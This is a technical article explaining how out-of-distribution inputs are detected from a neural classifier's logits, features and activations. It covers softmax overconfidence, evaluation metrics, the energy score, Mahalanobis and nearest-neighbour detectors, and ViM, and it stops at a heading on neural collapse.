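# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a neural network's features and neuron activations

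## What out-of-distribution detection is and why networks need it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. It is most needed where neural networks interpret images in cars, aircraft and clinics, because such a network returns an answer for every image, however strange. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of a driving network that classifies a scooter as a car. Nothing in the output shows that the network has extrapolated beyond its training images, so the planning software that receives it treats the scooter as a car.

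A classifier working as designed picks the best match from a fixed list of classes, so it assigns even an object missing from the list to one of those classes. Developers often assume that training, test and operating data all follow one distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. It fails on open roads and in hospitals. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a diagnostic model without OOD detection will classify an unknown disease as a known one.

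### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs match the labels on the training images.

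Neurons in the late layers tend to respond to high-level properties of the image, such as the presence of a wheel, where early ones respond to edges and colours. The list of neuron values at a chosen hidden layer is the input's feature vector. Most methods take it from the penultimate layer, the last before the class outputs. The final layer then computes one more weighted sum of the features for each class. These raw outputs are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

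$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes.

If a network with three classes outputs logits of 6 for "car", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "bicycle", the exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.976. Another image with logits of 1, −3 and −4 gets the same probabilities, even though every logit is five lower, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A probability of 0.976 therefore shows that the logit for "car" is much higher than the other two, but not whether the image resembles any car in the training set.

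### Why high confidence does not mean familiarity

A simple experiment shows how badly this can go. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing from a dataset called Fashion-MNIST. No digit is a sensible answer for a boot. Around 4,000 of the clothing images nevertheless received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1. (The same tutorial concedes that clothing alone makes a poor test set for a digit monitor.)

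The severity of this overconfidence depends on the network. In a similar test, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured a mean top probability of 0.654 on clothing and 0.991 on digits. They trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. Noise can produce higher confidence than clothing. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small leads in the logits into large leads in probability.

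Hein and his co-authors also proved that the problem is inherent to ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line until it enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increases, so the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin and the probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in that final region.

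Pixel values have a maximum, so real images cannot be scaled up forever and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. So Hein and colleagues tried the construction on random noise. For the digit network, a median scaling factor of just 1.5 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. After they forced the scaled noise back into the legal pixel range, 98.7% of it still had confidence above 95%.

More elaborate confidence estimates help only partly. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeats the digits-and-clothing comparison with MC-Dropout, which runs the network many times with random neurons switched off, averages the predictions, and measures how spread out the average is. Some clothing images still get very low uncertainty, and some digits get high uncertainty.

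### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier trained on animals. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that even the field's founding papers did not formally define this distinction, and they supplied a definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls where the training distribution has almost none.

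Whether an input is familiar to a network depends on its training set, which may not match the conditions the system was designed for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. The system isn't designed to handle Chinese signs. It is meant to handle a rare European sign, but the network may never have learned it if only a handful of training images contained it. An out-of-distribution detector should flag both.

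Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, such as when a network with no bicycle class receives an image of a bicycle. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks while the correct label stays the same, such as night instead of day, fog, a blurred lens, or a camera mount that has started to vibrate. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not.

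Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. For Zhang and colleagues, the ideal system accepts a blurry image of a dog and labels it correctly. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a critical analysis from 2024, recommends a separate detector for covariate shift because a system deployed at night may perform worse even when every object belongs to a known class. For a vehicle, the choice probably depends on whether the network still predicts correctly in fog, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar input.

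OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. For a digit classifier, handwritten letters are near and clothing is far. The digit network of Hein and his co-authors had a mean confidence of 0.821 on a set of handwritten letters and 0.654 on clothing. The boundary between near and far is partly a convention. For ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and his co-authors gave up on sorting OOD datasets by meaning and sorted them by how hard they were for existing detectors to detect.

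### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

Nearly every method uses a formula to assign each input an OOD score and a threshold to decide whether to accept the input or flag it. Many are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a trained network without retraining it.

Papers differ on whether a higher score means a more familiar input or a less familiar one. If higher means more familiar, the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. Flipping the signs of the score and the threshold and reversing the comparison gives the same detector.

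Engineers usually set the threshold with ID data alone, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Valdenegro-Toro warns that a detector trained on examples of OOD data tends to do well on those examples but fail on other kinds. The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and wrongly flags the other 5%. At ten camera frames per second, which Cheng and colleagues' tutorial gives as a realistic example for driving, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average.

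Two numbers dominate the published results. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Ten made-up inputs show how they work:

| Inputs | Scores (higher is more familiar) |
|---|---|
| Five ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
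| Five OOD | 0.96, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |

Pairing each ID input with each OOD input gives 25 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs, which here means all five, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.70. Two of the five OOD inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 40%.

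FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.70 had scored 0.90 instead, FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only slightly, to 0.88. Real results show a similar gap between the two measures. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten everyday classes, against cropped images from another collection. Using the network's top probability as the score gave a high AUROC of 0.953, but an FPR95 of 34.7%, meaning that more than a third of the cropped images were accepted as ID.

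AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are in practice, a limitation Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged when they adopted it. Readers comparing papers have to check which group counts as "positive", because the choice changes what the false positive rate measures, though it doesn't change AUROC. Liang and his co-authors treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 defined above. Zhang and his co-authors treat OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is a normal input wrongly flagged as OOD.

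### Two baselines from the output layer

The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it knowing that it is a misleading measure of confidence, because they observed that it can still rank inputs. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% gave most real digits higher confidence, and the score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. The score did worse on typeface characters, with an AUROC of 0.85 and an average confidence of 92%.

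Liang and his co-authors improved on this with ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. In the CIFAR-10 test above, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The comparison somewhat overstates ODIN's advantage, because they tuned its settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, and a deployed system would not have samples of the OOD inputs it will receive.

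The other standard baseline is the energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits:

$$S(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The name comes from physics, where the negative of this expression is a free energy, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score. The score reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The two images in the earlier example, with logits of 6, 2, 1 and 1, −3, −4, have identical softmax probabilities but energy scores of 6.02 and 1.02. Liu and his co-authors give a real example, in which an ordinary CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

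Switching a CIFAR-10 network from maximum softmax probability to the energy score cut its average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the datasets, including the house-number dataset that the pair described earlier came from.

Liu and colleagues' claim that the energy score tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution seems too strong for an ordinary classifier. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but shifts the energy score by that amount. Standard training therefore doesn't force the score to be high for common inputs and low for rare ones, even if it often turns out that way. The result about ReLU networks also applies to the energy score, which grows wherever the largest logit grows as the input is scaled up. Both baselines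 are still widely used, and *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still starts from the energy score.

### What hidden layers can reveal

Both baselines use the logits, which discard much of the information in the feature vector. In a network with 512 features and 10 classes, the final layer reduces 512 numbers to 10 weighted sums, so the feature vector can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. An unfamiliar object could produce a combination of features that no training image produced and still get a high logit for "car". No score that uses only the logits can distinguish such an input from a real car, but a method that uses the features might.

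Such methods fall into two families. One treats an input's feature vector as a point in space and uses its distance from the training data, its direction and its length. The other records which neurons were active together during training, or the range of values each one took, and flags an input whose activations do not fit the record. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of systems, developed most of the neuron-record methods. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan see the main difference between the families in how they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Geometric detectors mostly fit a statistical description to the training data, and some training inputs may fall outside it. A neuron record typically covers every training input by construction, so any input it flags is certain to differ from all of them in the recorded property.

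## Measuring distance from the training data in feature space

Feature space has one axis per neuron. Training images of the same class tend to lie close together in this space, and an unfamiliar image may lie away from all of them. Distance-based detectors measure how far away it is. The Mahalanobis detector compares the image's features with a statistical summary of each class, while nearest-neighbour detectors compare them with the stored features of training images.

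### Two correlated neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each one's value is measured relative to its average over the training images. Both values have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together, as they might if one neuron responded to wheels and the other to headlights. Two new inputs with values (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. The first fits the training pattern, but the second combines a high value on one neuron with a low value on the other, which almost never happened in training.

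Checking each neuron separately misses this. Cheng and colleagues' tutorial describes a simple check that flags any activation more than three standard deviations from that neuron's mean. Both inputs are two standard deviations from the mean on both neurons, so both pass. Narrower limits don't help, because limits of ±1.9 standard deviations would reject the ordinary input along with the strange one.

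The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account by measuring each displacement relative to how much the training data spread in that direction. Its square is

$$d^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

where $z$ is the new point, $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. For two neurons with values $a$ and $b$, mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

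$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The squared distance is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, for the point (2, 2) and (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80, for the point (2, −2). If the training values follow a two-dimensional Gaussian (the bell curve extended to two variables), about 12% of them have a squared distance above 4.2, and practically none have one above 80. A threshold of 6.0 would accept 95% of the training values. It would also accept the first point and flag the second.

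### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a post-hoc detector for image classifiers. The basic version has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector.
2. Average the vectors of each class to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
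3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

The score is the negative of that smallest distance, so a higher score means a more familiar input:

$$M(x) = -\min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$.

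Using one covariance matrix for all classes assumes that every class spreads around its mean in the same way. Sharing the matrix is partly a practical necessity, because the formula uses the matrix's inverse, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training images per class, and ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features, so a separate matrix for each class would not work.

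Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to model the features as Gaussian. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian, but this inference is weak because many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities.

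Multiplying out the squared Mahalanobis distance gives a term, $f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x)$, that the logits lack. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the classes and doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. It stays in the Mahalanobis score, however, and dominates when the features are very far from every class. As the noise images of Hein et al. are scaled up, softmax confidence rises towards 1, while the Mahalanobis score eventually falls without limit.

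Lee and colleagues made two additions. One shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, much as ODIN does. The other combines several layers: it computes class means, a covariance matrix and a score $M_\ell$ at the end of each block of layers, and adds the scores with weights, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. A small classifier (a logistic regression) learns the weights from example ID and OOD images. Early layers can help because they keep details that the penultimate layer may ignore, and on some datasets they separated the two groups better than the final features did. The additions account for much of the method's reported success, as results for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers show:

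| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with shifted pixels | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with combined layers | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% |

The basic version does much worse than ODIN here. The full version depends on its tuning data, which were 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the OOD images with adversarial images (ID images altered to fool the network). Some results barely changed, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that most later work uses only the penultimate layer.

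### Subtracting what all classes have in common

The basic detector often fails on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues investigated why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They gave a network trained on CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10, which look similar but show different classes. They then split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, ordered from highest to lowest variance. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther out than the CIFAR-100 images along the first 120 directions, but about equally far out along the rest.

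Those remaining directions still add noise to the total. If the features are Gaussian, each direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average, but the amount varies randomly from image to image. The sum over 500 uninformative directions has a standard deviation of about 32, which can easily hide a difference of 10 or 20 in the informative ones.

Ren and colleagues' correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one extra Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the class labels. It then subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian, $d_0^2$, from the squared distance to each class, $d_c^2$:

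$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)$$

The score is again the negative of the smallest value over all classes. The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same in directions where the class means coincide, so their contributions cancel. The overall Gaussian is wider in directions where the class means differ, so it subtracts less there. The correction therefore no longer treats all directions as equally informative, but it still assumes Gaussian features and a shared covariance matrix.

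For networks trained from scratch, replacing the plain distance with the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and from 0.885 to 0.897 with the roles reversed. On a genomics benchmark, AUROC rose from 0.531, barely better than guessing, to 0.690. The plain distance had reached 0.662 on the genomics task early in training but got worse as the network's classification accuracy improved, while the relative distance didn't show this decline.

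The benefit was less consistent for networks pre-trained on large datasets and then fine-tuned on the ID classes. For one such network, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), AUROC on the first CIFAR task fell from 0.944 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

Subtraction can also remove useful evidence, because an image that is unusual only in a direction shared by all classes no longer stands out. This may explain why, in Müller and Hein's tests of a ConvNeXtV2 network, the relative distance lowered FPR95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, but raised it from 30.4% to 33.2% on photographs of textures. On another network, it helped with both. It may also be possible to improve the covariance estimate. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*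 (2025) reports better near-OOD detection with both the plain and the relative distance after adjusting the covariance matrix dynamically.

### Removing differences in length

Müller and Hein began their own correction by testing the Gaussian assumption. In a space with a thousand dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian have nearly equal lengths, because the random variations in so many coordinates average out. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than they would under the Gaussian assumption, both within classes and between them.

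This variation distorted the score because inputs with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. As a result, the detector accepted many OOD images with short vectors. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case, since they often produce only weak activations.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances:

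$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

This brings the features closer to both assumptions by making their distribution within each class more nearly Gaussian and the spread of different classes more similar. On SwinV2-B, a measure of how much each class's variance deviates from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, normalising cut mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images on each of three networks, counting a test as failed if FPR95 reached 10%. The plain detector failed 5, 10 and 14 tests on the three networks, and the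 normalised one failed none. One drawback is that normalising discards the length of the feature vector, which some other detectors use as a signal in itself.

The gain from normalising depends on the network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested 12 vision transformers and found a much smaller improvement, with mean FPR95 falling from 37.2% to 36.0%. For one of the 12, normalising raised FPR95 by three percentage points. They generalised the step by dividing each vector by a power of its length, $\lVert f(x) \rVert^\beta$, so that $\beta = 0$ changes nothing and $\beta = 1$ normalises fully. The best value of $\beta$ varied widely between networks and between OOD datasets. Choosing $\beta$ for each network with a rule that uses only ID data lowered the mean to 35.3%.

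*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) added a term for how much an input's distances to the class means vary. A familiar input tends to be close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary widely, while an unfamiliar input is more often at a similar distance from all of them. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, FPR95 was 62.9% for the plain distance, 47.4% after normalising and 44.7% after also adding the new term. The last figure may slightly overstate the term's benefit, because Kim and Yoon chose its weight using held-out images from one of the five OOD test collections.

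### Nearest neighbours

All of these corrections keep the Gaussian model. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They ran a standard statistical test on the features of each class, and the test rejected a Gaussian distribution. This alone doesn't show that the Gaussian model is bad for detection, since with a large sample such tests reject a Gaussian distribution even when the deviations from it are harmless.

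Their method stores the normalised feature vector of every training image in what is known as a feature bank. For a new input, it normalises the feature vector, measures the ordinary distance to every vector in the bank and sorts the results. The score is the negative of the distance to the $k$-th nearest one:

$$S(x) = -\lVert \hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the training image whose normalised vector is the $k$-th closest.

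Normalising the vectors puts them all on a sphere of radius 1, so the distance between any two depends only on the angle between them. Without this step, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points worse. The ID vectors in that network were longer than the OOD ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions.

The distance to the $k$-th neighbour is also a rough measure of density. If a ball around the new point must be large to contain $k$ training points, training points are sparse in that region. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as applying Bayes' rule to the estimated density, provided OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training data are rare. The proof doesn't show that the density estimate is accurate, and such estimates are often poor in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

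In experiments on a CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour method had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. The results differed widely between OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on pictures of places (83.5% against 47.8%). On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the averages were 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 54.7% for nearest neighbours.

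### Choosing k, and the cost of memory and search

A very small $k$ makes the score sensitive to odd training images. Suppose an unfamiliar input lies at distance 0.1 from a mislabelled or damaged training photo and 0.9 from the next closest photo. The input looks familiar with $k = 1$ but not with $k = 2$. A very large $k$ can make an ordinary input look unfamiliar, because the input's $k$-th neighbour may belong to another class.

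Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best value also depends on the size of the bank. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10, and FPR95 stayed almost the same, at 54.3%. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest vectors worked about as well as using only the $k$-th.

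That 1% result matters because a full bank takes up a lot of memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so with 2,048 features per image at four bytes each, the full bank takes up about 10.5 gigabytes. The 1% sample takes up about 105 megabytes. The Mahalanobis detector stores only 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which take up about 25 megabytes in total.

Published timings differ on whether nearest-neighbour scoring or the Mahalanobis distance is faster. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for nearest-neighbour scoring with the full bank, 7.0 with the 1% sample, 35.8 for the Mahalanobis distance and 7.0 for the network with a softmax score. But in a later comparison on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour scoring took 258 seconds for five OOD datasets, while SSD, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, took 75. An exhaustive search of the full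 bank takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per image, while the Mahalanobis distance takes about 6 million if engineers transform the class means in advance. Sun and colleagues' slow Mahalanobis timing therefore probably reflects how they implemented it. Approximate search methods can speed up nearest-neighbour scoring but may occasionally miss the true neighbours.

### Extreme values in the feature bank

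The later timings come from *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that some vectors stored in the bank have extreme values on individual features. These vectors can be closer to OOD inputs than to ordinary ID inputs, which biases the distances.

They address this by clipping extreme values in the bank. For each feature, they compute the mean over the bank and limit how far values may deviate from it, setting the limit at a chosen percentile of the deviations. They move any stored value that deviates further to the nearest allowed value. For instance, if a feature's mean is 1 and the limit is 2, a stored value of 9 becomes 3. They leave the new input's features unchanged. Clipping added about four seconds to the 258 seconds.

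With nearest-neighbour scoring, clipping lowered FPR95 by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. It helped SSD much less. The paper presents the iNaturalist result as progress on near-OOD inputs, but the current version of the OpenOOD benchmark classes iNaturalist as far-OOD, so the result is weaker evidence for harder cases than it appears. Clipping could also remove useful detail. In a network with a thousand classes, a neuron that responds strongly to only one class will have extreme values for images of that class, and a limit computed over the whole bank would reduce those values. The average results still improved, so this may not happen often, or the lost detail may not matter much.

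### What the two approaches assume about the data

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that each class forms a single ellipsoidal cluster in feature space, with the same size, shape and orientation for every class. It fails when a class forms two separate clusters, as front and rear views of cars might. The class mean then falls between the clusters, where there are no training images, yet an input at the mean gets the highest possible in-distribution score. A nearest-neighbour detector could flag this input because it has no close neighbours in the training data.

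Nearest-neighbour scoring can also account for correlations between neurons without estimating them. In the two-neuron example, leaving normalisation aside, a bank of training points would have many entries around (2, 2) and none close to (2, −2). However, the bank needs enough points for every kind of legitimate input. If a class has only 20 images in the bank and $k$ is 50, the 50th neighbour of even a typical member of that class belongs to another class, so the detector may flag rare but legitimate inputs. The Mahalanobis detector works better for small classes because it estimates only the mean from the class itself and computes the covariance matrix from all classes together.

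The two also weight directions differently. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, so small deviations count heavily where the training data hardly vary. This gives the point (2, −2) a large distance, but it also makes the score sensitive to errors in small variances. The variance across the diagonal in that example is 0.1, and an estimate of 0.05 would double the squared distance from 80 to 160.

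Nearest-neighbour scoring uses Euclidean distance, so the directions with the most variance dominate. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that this causes failures in networks trained on a single kind of image, where a few directions that separate the classes hold most of the variance. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data in other directions, the difference adds little to the distance. The paper extends this criticism to the Mahalanobis distance, but the argument is less convincing there because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, which counteracts the effect.

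Which set of assumptions fits better depends on how the network was trained, even with the same architecture. Müller and Hein tested two ResNet-50 networks on the same OOD data. On one, FPR95 was 49.5% with the plain Mahalanobis distance and 67.8% with nearest neighbours. On the other, whose training pulled images of the same class together, it was 95.5% with the Mahalanobis distance and 47.0% with nearest neighbours. Normalising the features lowered the second network's Mahalanobis FPR95 to 44.5%, so feature length, rather than the shape of the classes, caused most of that failure.

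## Using the directions and lengths of feature vectors

Some detectors split a feature vector into parts before scoring it. They measure how much of the vector lies in the same directions as the features of training images, how closely its direction matches the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class, or how long it is.

### Why training features fill only a few directions

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first principal component is the direction with the highest variance. The second has the highest variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are as many components as features. The components are the eigenvectors of the points' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

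For the two correlated neurons with the inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2), the first component is the diagonal along which both neurons rise together. The variance is 1.9 along this diagonal and 0.1 along the other, which is the second component, so the first component accounts for 95% of the total variance. The ordinary input (2, 2) lies on the first component, and the strange input (2, −2) lies on the second.

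Variance is similarly concentrated in large layers. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) reports that in an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 512 components hold 95% of the variance. The concentration is stronger in networks trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photos. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that 64 of 2,048 components held over 88% of the variance on six of eight such datasets.

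The training loss helps explain this. It depends only on the class probabilities, and with $K$ classes, at most $K-1$ independent directions in feature space can change these probabilities. Variation in the remaining directions does not lower the loss, and weight decay tends to shrink that variation.

The top components span the principal subspace. Any feature vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, called the residual. Training images have small residuals, so a large residual suggests an unfamiliar input.

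### ViM: turning the residual into an extra logit

A residual alone ignores which class the input resembles, while the logits ignore much of what happens outside the directions they depend on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the two by treating "unfamiliar" as one more class with its own logit. Their method, virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

1. Shift the features so that a zero vector gives logits of zero, which removes the constants in the final layer.
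2. Find the principal subspace of the shifted training features. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 directions for layers with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones.
3. Compute the length of a new input's residual, $\lVert r(x) \rVert$.
4. Multiply it by a constant $\alpha$ to get the virtual logit, and include that logit in the softmax.

The score is the probability of the virtual class, so here a higher score means a less familiar input:

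$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K} + e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. It puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones, since a small residual would otherwise have little effect on the softmax.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the principal subspace is the plane of the first two, so the third neuron's value is the residual. The average residual length in training is 1.5 and the average largest logit is 6, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 4. Two images have features (3, 4, 1.5) and (3, 4, 2.5). If the final layer ignores the third neuron, both can have logits of 6, 2 and 1, and softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.976 in both cases. Their virtual logits are 6 and 10:

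$$\frac{403}{403 + 7.4 + 2.7 + 403} \approx 0.49 \qquad \frac{22{,}026}{403 + 7.4 + 2.7 + 22{,}026} \approx 0.98$$

Low logits also raise the score. The first image would score 0.99 if it had the same residual but logits of 1, −3 and −4. ViM gives inputs exactly the same ranking as $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$ minus the energy score.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with four OOD datasets. The FPR95 results show what each ingredient contributes:

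| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.9% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Residual length | 11.2% | 80.4% | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.1% | 65.0% | 53.3% |
| ViM | 4.7% | 55.7% | 41.5% |

ViM beat both of the scores it combines on every dataset, but two output-based methods did better than ViM on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues link this to residual size, which averaged 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for textures. ViM's advantage was also small on a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger image collection, where its average FPR95 was 18.1%, compared with 19.5% for the Mahalanobis distance.

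Later tests of ViM gave mixed results. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on one architecture trained on two datasets. ViM did better than maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 18.4% against 38.9%, but worse on CIFAR-100, at 86.2% against 58.7%. The CIFAR-100 result may be specific to that network or its settings, because *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested a smaller network of the same family on CIFAR-100 and found ViM better, at 76.6% against 83.7%.

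### Neural collapse

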